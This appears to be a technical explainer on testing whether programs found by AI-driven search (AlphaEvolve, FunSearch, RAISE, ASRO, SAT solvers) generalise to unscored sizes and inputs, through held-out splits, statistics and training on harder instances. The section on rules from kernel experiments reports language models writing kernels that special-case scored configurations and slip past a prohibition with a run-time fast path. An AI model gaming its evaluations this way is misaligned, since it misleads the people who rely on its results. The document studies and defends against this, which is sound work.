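A scheme may also work only in some number systems. In 2022, AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system based on reinforcement learning, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. It works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, such as arithmetic modulo 2. Applying it recursively to larger matrices gives an exponent of log₄ 47, or about 2.78, but only in the same arithmetic.

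In arithmetic modulo 2, any term that appears twice disappears. Suppose a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices computes the top-left entry of the product correctly, except that it adds 2*a*₁₂*b*₂₁. If every entry of both matrices is 1, the answer should be 4, but the scheme gives 6. Both numbers are 0 modulo 2. The extra term is 0 modulo 2 whatever the entries are, so no test modulo 2 could reveal the error.

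AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices uses complex numbers, but Dumas and colleagues removed them with a change of coordinates that keeps the number of multiplications the same and leaves only rational coefficients. The new scheme works wherever you can divide by 2. AlphaTensor's scheme covers fields where 1 + 1 = 0, so together the two schemes multiply 4×4 matrices over any field with at most 48 multiplications. Dumas and colleagues did the same for AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, which takes 63 multiplications where the previous best was 66.

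Other researchers deliberately search modulo 2 or 3, where there are fewer possible coefficients, and then try to extend what they find. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) describes the usual method, Hensel lifting:

1. Start with a scheme that is correct modulo 2.
2. Solve a system of linear equations for corrections that make it correct modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on.
3. After enough steps, look for ordinary fractions that match the coefficients.
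4. Check the resulting scheme exactly.

This usually works, but the result can have limits. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) lifted most of its best schemes to whole-number coefficients, but for seven matrix formats lifting gave only fractional ones. The scheme for 2×5 by 5×8 matrices has denominators divisible by 3, 5 and 7, so it fails in arithmetic modulo any of those primes. The scheme for 3×4 by 4×8 matrices has denominators with twelve different prime factors.

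According to *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026), a few hundred small random changes to a scheme are often enough to remove its fractions, but it is not known which schemes have whole-number versions.

Results about the exponent need the same check. OpenAI proved its 9/4 upper bound over the complex numbers, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) gives a version of the proof that works over every field.

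### Scoring one program at many sizes

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode to look for constructions that work at infinitely many sizes. One problem was to make a Kakeya set, which contains a complete line in every direction, as small as possible. The set lies in a *d*-dimensional space with arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, which has *p*^*d* points. The evaluator ran each program at many large values of *p* and averaged the sizes of the resulting sets, after adjusting for the size of the space.

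A good average didn't settle the matter, so the researchers went through further steps:

1. They asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, for an exact formula for the size of the sets and a proof of it.
2. They compared the formula with the actual sizes at several primes.
3. For one construction, they used another system, AlphaProof, to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

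In three dimensions, they obtained a Kakeya set with

*p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8*

points. The previous best bound had the same first two terms but a less precise remainder. The construction works for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. At *p* = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points. At *p* = 7, it gives 128.5, which can't be the size of any set, so the restriction is necessary for the formula. Half of all primes, roughly speaking, are outside its scope.

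Four dimensions proved much harder, and many of the methods that had worked in three dimensions failed. AlphaEvolve found a good four-dimensional construction, but the size of its sets depends on elliptic curves and has no exact formula. The researchers therefore couldn't compare a prediction with the actual sizes. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand, as they did in five dimensions. Both results are for the same class of primes as before and improve only the smaller terms of earlier bounds.

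Another experiment shows how an improvement can be limited to small sizes. A Nikodym set is similar to a Kakeya set, but every point of the space must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve hints from a published construction and asked it to write a program for that construction. After a few hundred rounds, the program matched the published construction and slightly improved on it, using heuristics that "happen to work well for small primes". This is a common risk when the score is an average over sizes. A trick that removes 2*p* points from a set of about *p*² points shrinks the set by 18% at *p* = 11 but by 0.2% at *p* = 1,009.

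In another case involving Nikodym sets, researchers extended a discovery much further than the search had. AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional construction used complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces and added an argument based on random choices. This gave a better construction, with a proof that covers every dimension from 3 upwards when *p* is large.

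### Local corrections

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) applies AlphaEvolve to three conjectures. The evolved programs start from a flawed candidate and repair it in small steps, and the evaluator measures how many flaws remain. Bérczi presents the results as conjectures about which repairs are enough and claims no proofs.

One of the three, the Alon–Tarsi conjecture, shows that a method can depend entirely on whether a size is odd or even. A Latin square of order *n* is an *n* × *n* grid in which each of *n* symbols appears once in every row and column. Each square is classed as "even" or "odd" depending on the order of the symbols in its rows and columns. Swapping the first two rows reverses the contribution of each of the *n* columns. If *n* is odd, the swap turns every even square into an odd one and vice versa, so there are equally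 many of each. If *n* is even, the reversals cancel and each square keeps its class.

At order 3, for example, there are six even squares and six odd ones. At order 2, both squares are even. The conjecture states that the two counts differ for every even *n*. A search for a way to pair even squares with odd ones would find this swap immediately if it scored only orders 3, 5 and 7, but the swap would fail on every square of order 4.

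This kind of program is also harder to check than one that outputs a cap set, even at a single size, because a cap set is one object, while a pairing rule has to work on every Latin square of that order. There are 576 Latin squares of order 4 and about 10²⁰ of order 8. Bérczi's evaluator required each rule to be a consistent pairing on a fixed set of test squares, which leaves almost all the larger squares untested.

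Bérczi took two precautions against overfitting. The test sets included cases chosen for their difficulty. The evaluator also relabelled each case at random several times and typically counted the worst result, because a correct method shouldn't depend on how the rows or symbols are numbered. Neither precaution guards against failure at untested sizes or in untested number systems. For example, the experiments on Rota's basis conjecture covered only sets of vectors modulo 2, in at most 13 dimensions.

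### The order of checks

The easiest checks can only disprove a general claim, so it makes sense to do them first and look for a proof only if the claim passes them.

1. Run the program at sizes that the search never scored, both between the scored sizes and above them. Check each output completely, and check its quality as well as its validity, since Holden's third lifted set was valid but too small to be useful. If there is a formula, write down its prediction before running the program. For the circle, a single extra size would have been enough.
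2. Try awkward sizes: primes, odd numbers, numbers that aren't perfect squares, and primes with different remainders when divided by 4. AlphaEvolve's tiling program for the Olympiad problem was optimal at every perfect square and unreliable in between. For an algebraic scheme, try other number systems too, including arithmetic modulo 2 and modulo any prime that divides a denominator.
3. Look for a proof, and compare its conditions with the claim. A proof for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doesn't cover *p* = 7, and a proof for complex numbers may not hold modulo 2. If nobody finds a proof, the general statement is a conjecture, and anyone who reports it should list the sizes that someone has checked.

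## Designing the held-out test

Packing rules, schedulers and kernels rarely come with a proof that covers every input, so claims about unscored inputs have to rest on a test. The steps of that test need to happen in this order:

1. Write down the claim: the kind of input, the range of sizes, the baseline and the result that would count as a pass.
2. Split the instances into scored, validation and held-out sets before the search starts.
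3. Keep the held-out instances, and any description of them, out of the language model's prompts and feedback.
4. Run the search on the scored instances, then choose one finalist on the validation instances.
5. Freeze the finalist's code, and run it and the baselines once on the held-out instances.
6. Report the result, whether or not the finalist passed.

*Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from vehicle routing. The system starts with a workable set of delivery routes. A rule repeatedly picks a few routes, and a standard solver reorganises the customers on them. GPT-6 Astra made 157 attempts at writing this rule, and the researchers scored them on 90 instances. They ran the best 12 programs on 90 validation instances, froze the winner, and tested it on 270 new instances of the same kind and 270 from a different generator.

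On the validation instances, the top three programs cut routing costs by 5.24%, 5.20% and 5.18%. On the held-out instances, the second and third programs did better than the first in all seven test settings. Wang and colleagues still reported the validation winner as their main result and labelled the other two exploratory. If they had switched, they would have used the held-out instances to choose a program, and its score on them would no longer have been a fair test.

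Several groups enforce the third step with software. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets agents submit programs for 36 optimisation problems and receive scores on a development set, but hides the test data and the scoring code. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) runs every submission on both the training instances and a withheld 20%, and returns only the training results to the agent.

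*CO-Bench* has no separate validation set, so it uses the development set both to guide the search and to pick the best of 64 candidates. The final test is still fair because the test data play no part in the choice. But the chosen candidate may be the one that most overfitted the development set, so a validation set mainly helps to choose a better candidate to test.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, written for AlphaEvolve users, recommends out-of-sample validation for machine-learning pipelines and agent tuning. For classical operations research, which includes bin packing, it suggests only that users compute the objective directly. The packing rules failed on new lists, so these problems need held-out instances too.

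### What each kind of split can show

| Held-out instances | What they can reveal | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws from the scored distribution | Luck on the scored instances | It works on this kind of input at these sizes |
| Other distributions | Reliance on particular item sizes or data patterns | It works on the distributions tested |
| Larger and smaller sizes | Fixed costs, missing code paths, slow growth | It works across the range of sizes tested |
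| A later time period | Reliance on the events of one period | It works on this system's near-future workload |
| Other data sources | Reliance on one organisation or generator | It works for similar users elsewhere |

It helps to vary the kind of instance and its size separately. Wang and colleagues ran the search on instances with 500 customers, then tested the program on instances from a new generator with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 customers. Their program beat two neural-network rules at 500, so changing the kind of instance was enough to produce a lead.

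*EPOCH* does something similar for packing rules. It scores candidates on four Weibull lists of 1,000 or 5,000 items, with bins of capacity 100. Its six held-out sets combine three lengths (1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 items) with two capacities (100 and 500), so a reader can separate the effect of length from that of capacity. But each set has only five lists, all Weibull, and none has fewer than 1,000 items. *PathWise* (2026) tests on more and larger instances than earlier studies. Larger instances alone would not have revealed the weakness of the FunSearch uniform rule, which loses to Best-Fit only on short lists.

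Similar instances should stay on the same side of the split. If ten formulas describe the same chip and five go on each side, the test measures whether a solver works on more formulas from that chip, not whether it works on other chips. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *Benchmarks selection* describes one way to group instances. The organisers sort them into domains, draw a fixed number from each, and take at most 5% of the whole set from any one submitter.

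### A time split: SAT solvers

A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Solvers compete every year on a new set of formulas, which makes a time split easy. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system in which language-model agents rewrite whole solvers. The system started from five 2024 competition solvers and ran for 70 cycles, scoring the rewritten solvers on all 400 formulas from that year. The researchers then ran the evolved solvers on the 400 formulas from 2025, with the usual limit of 5,000 seconds per formula.

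| Solver | Solved in Yu and colleagues' runs | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Three evolved solvers | 347, 345 and 344 | did not compete |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, 2025 winner | 334 | 327 |
| Kissat-public, second place | 331 | 321 |

This is good evidence that the gains weren't confined to the 2024 formulas. Yu and colleagues also reran the competition's top solvers on their own machines, where the solvers solved more formulas than in the official runs. Comparing 347 with the official 327 would have inflated the lead from 13 to 20. Comparing raw totals between years would be even more misleading. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the 2026 winner solved only 276, but on different formulas and hardware.

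The time split is less strict than it sounds. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists only 184 of the 400 formulas as new submissions. Another 116 were older submissions that no competition had used, and 100 came from an anniversary track. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2024 set also included 100 formulas from an anniversary track, so the two sets may overlap. Results on the 184 new formulas alone would be stronger evidence. The competition's former No-limits track scored solvers only on newly submitted formulas (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*).

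The lead of 13 could also be partly luck. It depends only on formulas that exactly one of the two solvers solves. If there are *m* of these and the solvers are equally good, the lead has a standard deviation of about √*m*. A lead of 13 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if *m* is 43 or less, and *m* can't be worked out from the published totals. Luck plays a larger part when formulas are related, as those from the same participant may be, and one participant can contribute up to 20.

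Yu and colleagues don't say whether they used the 2024 or the 2025 results to choose the three evolved solvers they report. If they used the 2025 results, the 2025 formulas served as validation instances. They also couldn't isolate the effect of individual changes, because the search had added more than 10,000 lines of entangled code, so the test supports claims only about whole solvers.

The paper presents the result as a win over human-designed solvers, but Green and colleagues note that AE-Kissat-MAB's developers had used language models too. The 2026 SAT Competition has separate awards for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, so its organisers can now run such tests themselves. According to SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, the competition also renews its test data by requiring each team in the main track to submit 20 formulas that no earlier competition has used.

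### Six rules from the kernel experiments

*Gaming Without an Attacker* draws six rules from its failed kernels. Most of them apply to any program search.

1. **Check task descriptions for leaks.** A text search of every prompt for the held-out values would have caught the three task descriptions that gave theirs away. The description can still tell the model what to support by giving a range, such as "any modulus below 2²³", without naming the test value.
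2. **Avoid test values that a model can guess.** Only a handful of moduli are in common use for the Kyber type of transform, so a program can have a branch for each. It can't have one for each of 100,000 possible sizes. Two held-out sizes in the first suite, 192 and 1,536, exposed specialised kernels because the models had prepared only for powers of two. Random sizes don't stop a program from treating a whole range differently, so the test should vary the data as well.
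3. **Don't rely on prohibitions.** One task forbade kernels from fixing configuration values in advance. The winning kernel obeyed by reading the degree at run time, then switched to a fast path if the degree was 2.
4. **Inspect the code, but know what inspection misses.** A text search for conditions on configuration values takes seconds and finds explicit branches. It can't find a lookup table that overflows the registers or a huge constant that is wrong by 5.
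5. **Measure performance as well as correctness.** All nine kernels tuned to the scored configurations gave correct answers on the held-out one, but eight ran slower than the original code.
6. **Report why each failure occurred.** The 30% failure rate counts a sampler that returned wrong samples and a wave-equation kernel that had no room to improve as one failure each. For every failure, the paper's graders had to cite specific code or measurements that someone else could check.

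The evidence for these rules varies in strength. A controlled experiment supports the link between leaks and dedicated branches, and a proof supports the advice about guessable values. The evidence for the rule about prohibitions comes mainly from one kernel, but the rule is still sensible because a held-out test works whether or not the model follows instructions.

*CO-Bench* shows why a held-out test should report validity as well as average score. FunSearch had the best average score, 0.842 against 0.797 for classical solvers. But the best agents produced programs that were valid on every test instance for only 55.5% of problems, compared with 61.1% for the classical solvers.

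### A worked example for a packing rule

Suppose a team wants to claim that an evolved rule beats Best-Fit on lists of 60 to 1,000 items, with item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100 and bins of capacity 150. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Set | Lists | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | 200 | Guide the search |
| Validation | 400 | Choose among ten finalists |
| Held-out, claimed scope | 1,200 | Decide whether the rule passes |
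| Held-out, 20 to 59 items | 400 | Show what happens on shorter lists |
| Held-out, Weibull sizes | 400 | Show what happens on another distribution |

Before the search, the team freezes the code that generates the lists. The team generates the held-out lists only after freezing the finalist, so nobody can leak them before then. They divide the 1,200 lists equally among three length bands and draw the exact lengths at random within each band.

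The baselines are Best-Fit and Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold rule. The team tunes the two thresholds on the scored lists, so the simple rule has the same information as the evolved one. Sun and colleagues did the same for their classical solvers, spending about half an hour per problem.

The number of lists needed depends on *s*, the standard deviation of the difference between two rules on the same list. A 95% interval of plus or minus *h* requires about (1.96*s*/*h*)² lists. In a pilot with classical rules, *s* is 2 percentage points of excess bins for the shortest lists. An *h* of 0.2 percentage points therefore requires 384 lists, which the team rounds up to 400 per band.

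The team also writes down a pass rule with two conditions:

- In every length band, the whole 95% interval for the lead over Best-Fit is above zero.
- Over all 1,200 lists, the whole 95% interval for the lead over the two-threshold rule is above zero.

Requiring the rule to meet every condition doesn't make it more likely to pass by chance, so the intervals need no correction for multiple comparisons. They would have to be wider if meeting any one condition were enough. Wang and colleagues widened their intervals to allow for 21 comparisons.

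After the search, the team runs all the rules on the held-out lists. For each list, it subtracts the evolved rule's excess bins from Best-Fit's, then averages the differences.

| List length | Lists | Lead over Best-Fit (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 199 | 400 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| 200 to 499 | 400 | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| All | 1,200 | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.4 |

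Using the same lists for both rules makes the intervals much narrower. In the shortest band, the standard error is 2/√400, or 0.1 points. If each rule had run on its own 400 lists, and each rule's excess had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error would have been 0.21 points.

The rule leads the two-threshold rule by 0.2 points (0.1 to 0.3), so it meets the second condition. It fails the first because the interval for the shortest lists includes zero, even though the overall lead is clear.

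The team can still report the leads in the two longer bands, because it chose those bands in advance and the intervals stay well above zero after a correction for three comparisons. However, if it decides after seeing the results that the rule works from 120 items upwards, it needs new lists to test that claim.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to tell whether the test was fair and what the result means:

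- the claim and the pass rule, with the date the researchers fixed them
- the number of candidates the search scored and the number of finalists
- the source and size of each set, and how the researchers grouped related instances
- every use of the held-out instances, including tests that the program failed
- how the researchers tuned the baselines, and confirmation that they reran them on the same instances, hardware and time limits
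- paired differences with intervals for each group of instances, along with the worst results
- the cause of each failure

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Wang and colleagues compared their program with two neural networks and with Centroid, a simple rule that groups nearby routes. The table shows the program's lead over each baseline in percentage points of routing cost, with the same repair solver as in the search.

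| Test instances | Over Centroid | Over the two neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Same generator, 500 customers | −0.07 | −0.15 and −0.17 |
| New generator, 500 customers | −0.04 | 0.24 and 0.51 |
| New generator, 2,000 customers | 0.01 | 0.49 and 0.62 |

The paper emphasises the program's lead over the neural networks on new instances. But the program roughly tied with Centroid on those instances, so Centroid must have beaten the networks by about as much, probably because the networks generalised poorly. The test therefore supports the claim that the program generalises, but not the claim that the search improved on the simple Centroid rule.

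### When a held-out set is used up

A held-out set is no longer held out once someone uses its results to change the program, choose between candidates or revise the claim. Detailed results can use up the set after a single look because they show which instances went badly. Pass-or-fail answers use it up more slowly. The feedback formula from *Gaming Without an Attacker* gives a margin of 0.039*B* for a single test on 1,200 instances with no earlier feedback, where *B* is the range of possible scores. The margin rises to 0.055*B* after five pass-or-fail answers and 0.126*B* after 50. A team with a large held-out set can therefore test a few more finalists if it sees only whether each one passed and reports every attempt.

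Public collections also become less reliable as held-out tests even when no single team misuses them. Researchers have reported packing results on OR1 to OR4 for years, so anyone who picks the rule with the best published results on those instances is using them for validation. The instances are also old enough that they may appear in a language model's training data.

### When no new data exist

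If an operator has only one set of recordings, several weaker tests are still possible.

With traces from six regions, the team can run six searches, each leaving out a different region, and test each winning program on the region its search left out. This takes six times as much computation as a single search, and it shows how well the search method's programs usually perform on a region they weren't developed on. It doesn't test the program the team will adopt, because that program comes from a search on all six regions.

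A held-out test can change something that shouldn't affect the result. For example, doubling every item size and the bin capacity should leave a packing unchanged, so this test would have exposed the FunSearch rules' dependence on units without any new lists of items.

Testing a heuristic on artificial instances, or searching for failures as AIChilles does, can disprove a broad claim about its performance. Passing these tests is weaker evidence for the claim, because the artificial instances may lack whatever makes real ones difficult.

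A held-out test can use data that arrives after the program is frozen. For example, a scheduler's operator can test a new program on the next month's workload. During that month, the new program can run alongside the old one without controlling anything, which also lets the operator measure how long it takes to compute its decisions.

If none of these is practical, the claim has to be limited to the tested data. "This policy costs 6% less on these 40 traces" may be true, but it doesn't show how the policy would perform on other traces.

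## Changing the search so that its results carry over

A held-out test can show that a heuristic fails on new inputs, but it can't fix the heuristic. To find one that works more widely, developers have to change what the search rewards. They have five main ways to do this.

| Change | Gap it can reduce | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More instances of the same kind | Sampling error | Evaluator time | Strong, from theory and experiments |
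| More varied instances | Distribution shift | Choosing the variety in advance | Good on one routing problem |
| Mixed sizes | Size extrapolation | Low for small sizes, high for large ones | Mostly indirect |
| Instances chosen to defeat the current heuristic | Distribution shift | A second search | Promising, but some tests overlap with the training design |
| Limits on program length | Sampling error, in theory | Good long programs may be lost | Mixed |

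### More instances and mixed sizes

Halving the inflation of the winner's score takes four times as many instances of the same kind, and so about four times as much evaluation. Fewer instances are needed if the search never sees their scores. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* describes a method in which a language model reads some training examples and writes several programs, and the method keeps the one that does best on validation examples. The error grows very slowly with the number of programs, as it does whenever all the programs are written before any are scored. But a model that gets no scores can't build on what worked, and in the spot-machine experiments, detailed feedback produced better policies than an average cost alone.

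The main evidence for using mixed sizes comes from Hyde's packing experiments, in which rules evolved on longer lists did better on long lists and worse on short ones. Adding short lists would take little extra computation, since fifty lists of 60 items would add only 12% to the 25,000 items in five lists of 5,000. However, because these rules have no information about how far through a list they are, training on mixed lengths would produce a compromise rather than the best rule for every length.

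Programs that receive the size as an input can avoid the compromise by handling each scored size separately. GPT-5.5's Fourier kernel did this for three sizes and was very slow at a fourth. Drawing new sizes at random during the search would make it harder for programs to handle each size separately.

### RAISE: hard instances near the training set

*RAISE* adds hard instances while the search is running. Its stated goal is the heuristic with the best worst-case result over every instance within a distance ε of some training instance. The distance between instances *a* and *b* is the average absolute difference between their descriptions, which are lists of *n* numbers:

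*d(a, b) = (1/n) × (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|)*

For packing, the description is the distribution of item sizes. Suppose items come in four sizes, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one list and 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 in another. The differences are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.1.

The outer search works much like EoH, with a population of ten heuristics and a budget of 1,000 language-model calls. After every five generations, an inner search looks for a list that the current best heuristic packs badly:

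1. It creates eight random sets of 18 numbers. Nine of the numbers say how much to add or subtract of nine basic shapes, such as uniform, Gaussian, two-peaked or mostly small items. The others adjust those shapes and change the list's length by up to 10%.
2. It applies each set to the average training distribution, which gives a new distribution of item sizes.
3. If the new distribution is more than ε from the nearest training list, it moves the distribution back in a straight line until the distance is exactly ε. In the example above, a limit of 0.05 would give shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2.
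4. It draws a list from each distribution and runs the heuristic on it.
5. It keeps the four sets of numbers that caused the most waste, recombines and mutates them, and repeats the process for four generations.
6. It adds the worst list to the scored instances, and the outer search rescores its whole population.

The inner search makes no language-model calls, so a run costs about $1.79, compared with $1.78 for EoH. However, a run needs more computing because it makes roughly 18,000 packing evaluations instead of 5,000.

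RAISE ranks heuristics by their average result over the scored lists rather than their worst, because single outliers made the worst-case ranking unstable. It is therefore closer to ordinary search on a growing, harder training set than its stated goal suggests.

### RAISE's results on shifted inputs

The training set was five Weibull lists of 5,000 items each, with bins of capacity 200. The table shows excess bins on new lists of the same length and capacity but with different item sizes. The EoH rule here came from a new run on the same five training lists.

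| Item sizes | Best-Fit | EoH rule | RAISE, ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.717% | 5.182% | 1.954% |
| Normal | 2.803% | 6.308% | 2.914% |
| Lognormal | 1.914% | 1.321% | 1.253% |
| Exponential | 0.300% | 5.303% | 0.314% |
| Triangular | 3.006% | 5.765% | 1.919% |
| Average | 1.948% | 4.776% | 1.671% |

RAISE removes most of the EoH rule's losses, but Best-Fit still wins on three of the five distributions. Best-Fit also wins on average at three of the four bin capacities when lists have 1,000 items. RAISE wins at all four capacities when lists have 5,000 or 10,000 items. Over all 60 test sets, RAISE's average excess is 1.95%, compared with about 2.10% for Best-Fit.

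Even this small lead is uncertain. The researchers tried four values of ε and reported the one that did best on these test sets, so the test lists also served as validation lists. At 5,000 items and capacity 200, the other three values gave averages of 2.859%, 2.021% and 1.930%, and the mean of all four is 2.12%, slightly worse than Best-Fit. The scheduling and routing experiments reused ε = 0.002 without retuning it, and RAISE's advantage over EoH in them ranged from −0.1% to 1.2%.

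The test distributions also overlap with the inner search, which mixes nine shapes, including three of the five test families (uniform, Gaussian and triangular). The other two families, lognormal and exponential, are a more independent test. Adding hard instances cut the average excess on exponential sizes from 1.21% to 0.48%, but on lognormal sizes it rose from 1.40% to 1.45%.

Across all five families, the same comparison gives 3.60% without the inner search and 1.95% with it. This is the best evidence that hard instances help, but each figure comes from a single run, and other results suggest that runs vary a lot. Removing the check on distance gave an average of 2.01%. Keeping the check but skipping step 3, which pulls distributions back towards the training set, gave 5.96%, worse than using no hard instances. Both changes let the inner search move far from the training lists, so it is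 odd that only the second made the results much worse.

It is unclear how much the distance limit matters. If the description has one entry for each of the 200 possible sizes, then ε = 0.002 lets the inner search change the sizes of 20% of the items, and ε = 0.01 allows any distribution. The run with ε = 0.01 still did about as well as Best-Fit.

The evolved rule favours nearly full bins, as Best-Fit does, and gives extra credit when the space left over could hold more items slightly smaller than the current one. It depends less on units than FunSearch's rule because almost every term is a ratio, but one term subtracts 0.002 for each unit of space left over, a penalty that matters more in larger bins.

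### ASRO: heuristics against generators

Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, let a language model write the programs that generate instances as well as the heuristics. Their system, Algorithm Space Response Oracles (ASRO), treats the two as opponents in a zero-sum game. A heuristic's loss is its average gap, meaning how far its solutions fall short of a reference solution or bound, and the generator's gain is the same number. Each of eight rounds has four steps:

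1. Run every heuristic on instances from every generator and record the average gaps.
2. Calculate the mix of generators that is hardest for the existing heuristics, and the mix of heuristics that copes best with the existing generators.
3. Search for a new heuristic that does well against the mix of generators, and for a new generator that causes large gaps for the mix of heuristics.
4. Add both programs to the pools, without discarding the old ones.

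Suppose there are two of each, with these gaps:

| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic A | 2% | 8% |
| Heuristic B | 6% | 4% |

If each generator supplies half of the instances, heuristics A and B both have an average gap of 5%, so the next heuristic has to get below 5% on that mix. Using A a quarter of the time and B the rest gives an average gap of 5% against either generator, so the next generator has to produce instances on which this combination has a larger gap. A heuristic can't succeed by exploiting only the newest generator's weaknesses, because the older generators stay in the pool.

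The main baseline was EoH, which used the same kind of program search but trained only on a fixed, ordinary generator. ASRO also drew at least 30% to 40% of its instances from that generator. These are the gaps on packing lists:

| Lists | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull (the kind EoH trained on) | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Falkenauer U, random order | 5.00% | 4.53% |
| Falkenauer T, random order | 12.11% | 7.11% |
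| Hard28, random order | 8.40% | 8.06% |
| Hard28, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |

The last row has by far the largest gain, but it is not an independent test. Lists that start with the smallest items are hard for greedy rules. With bins of capacity 10 and items of 3, 3, 3, 7, 7 and 7, Best-Fit puts all the 3s together and needs four bins, although pairing each 3 with a 7 would need only three. The prompt for ASRO's packing generators required the difficulty to come from the order in which items arrive, and one of the generators that Ke and colleagues print sorts its items. EoH's training lists had no such ordering. When the items in the same benchmark arrived in random order, the gain was only 0.34 points.

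The Falkenauer T result is more convincing. In these lists, an optimal packing fills every bin exactly with three items. One of ASRO's generators also builds groups of items that exactly fill a bin, and the search found this method without any suggestion from the prompt.

ASRO also improved on EoH in all seven families of a vehicle-routing benchmark, cutting the gap by 14% to 59%. Here the prompt suggested clustered customers, uneven demands and tight vehicle capacities, and the benchmark families vary in similar ways. Someone who already knows which features matter can put them in a prompt, but these results don't show that ASRO would have found them without being told.

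### How far variety goes without an opponent

The third problem is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It is a cleaner test because the generator prompt named no particular layouts and the test instances came from TSPLIB, a decades-old public library. Ke and colleagues also compared ASRO with two simpler ways of varying the training data, using the same program search. One trained on a fixed mixture of five layouts: uniform, clustered, grid-like, ring-shaped and two-scale. The other pitted only the newest heuristic against the newest generator, discarding all the earlier ones.

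| Test instances | EoH, uniform layouts | EoH, five layouts | Newest opponents only | ASRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 cities | 0.77% | 0.44% | 0.30% | 0.23% |
| 201 to 500 | 1.99% | 1.17% | 1.06% | 0.67% |
| 501 to 1,000 | 3.40% | 2.03% | 2.22% | 1.73% |
| Over 1,000 | 4.20% | 3.66% | 3.50% | 2.82% |
| New uniform layouts | 0.27% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 0.06% |

The fixed mixture, which required only a list of five layouts, achieved 39% to 82% of ASRO's gain on the library instances and barely worsened results on uniform layouts. This is the strongest evidence for training on varied instances.

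The comparison also gave ASRO more time. When ASRO and ordinary EoH each had 2,200 seconds, ASRO still beat EoH in every comparison, but its gap was 2.42% on instances with 501 to 1,000 cities and 3.99% on larger ones. The fixed mixture had smaller gaps in both groups, although its running time isn't given. Varied instances are probably the better first choice for someone with little computing time.

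The choice of instances can matter more than the choice of language model. ASRO with the small and fairly old LLaMA-3-8B beat EoH with the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 in every group except the one with the largest instances. The gains also depend on the underlying search. When ASRO used ReEvo's search instead of EoH's, it improved the library results by only 0.08 to 0.19 points.

For packing, the evidence that varied training data helps is less direct. *RAISE* includes a rule from EoH-S, a system that evolves sets of complementary heuristics and was trained on 128 varied lists. The rule's average excess was 1.83% in the comparison where the EoH rule had 4.78%, but EoH-S differs from EoH in its search as well as its training data. EoH-S also needed about 128,000 packing evaluations, seven times as many as RAISE.

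*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) describes a system that evolves new travelling salesman instances alongside heuristics for different types of instance. Keeping the instances fixed raised the average gap from 9.57% to 10.24%. Removing the structure that keeps a separate heuristic for each type raised it to 13.12%, so evolving the instances accounted for a fairly small part of the system's success.

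### Which hard instances are worth adding

An instance can look hard for a heuristic when even the best possible solution would score badly. RAISE measures waste against a lower bound, the total item size divided by the bin capacity. When items are slightly larger than half a bin, even an optimal packing needs far more bins than this bound. RAISE's inner search can therefore improve its objective by moving towards such items, even when no better packing exists. ASRO mostly avoids this problem by using the true optimum where a solver can prove it and a stronger bound elsewhere. Gungordu and colleagues compare two heuristics on each new instance, so an instance counts as hard for one only if the other does better.

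Instances also have to be valid and reasonably likely. Any list of items that fit in a bin is a valid packing instance, but a scheduler's inputs must satisfy many constraints, and a search for failures will exploit any that the developers forgot to write down. Rare instances cause a different problem. Suppose two rules have these results:

| | Ordinary lists | Hard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 2% | 6% |
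| Rule B | 3% | 5% |

If 10% of real lists are hard, rule A averages 2.4% and rule B 3.2%, so A is the better choice. A worst-case objective would pick B, and so would a plain average over five ordinary lists and ten hard ones, where A scores 4.67% and B 4.33%. RAISE's cost estimate assumes 15 lists per candidate, which implies roughly this mix of ordinary and hard lists. The RAISE paper has no table of results on new Weibull lists, where any loss from giving hard lists too much weight should appear. When Zhou and colleagues penalised every weakness that AIChilles found, most of the gain in transaction scheduling disappeared.

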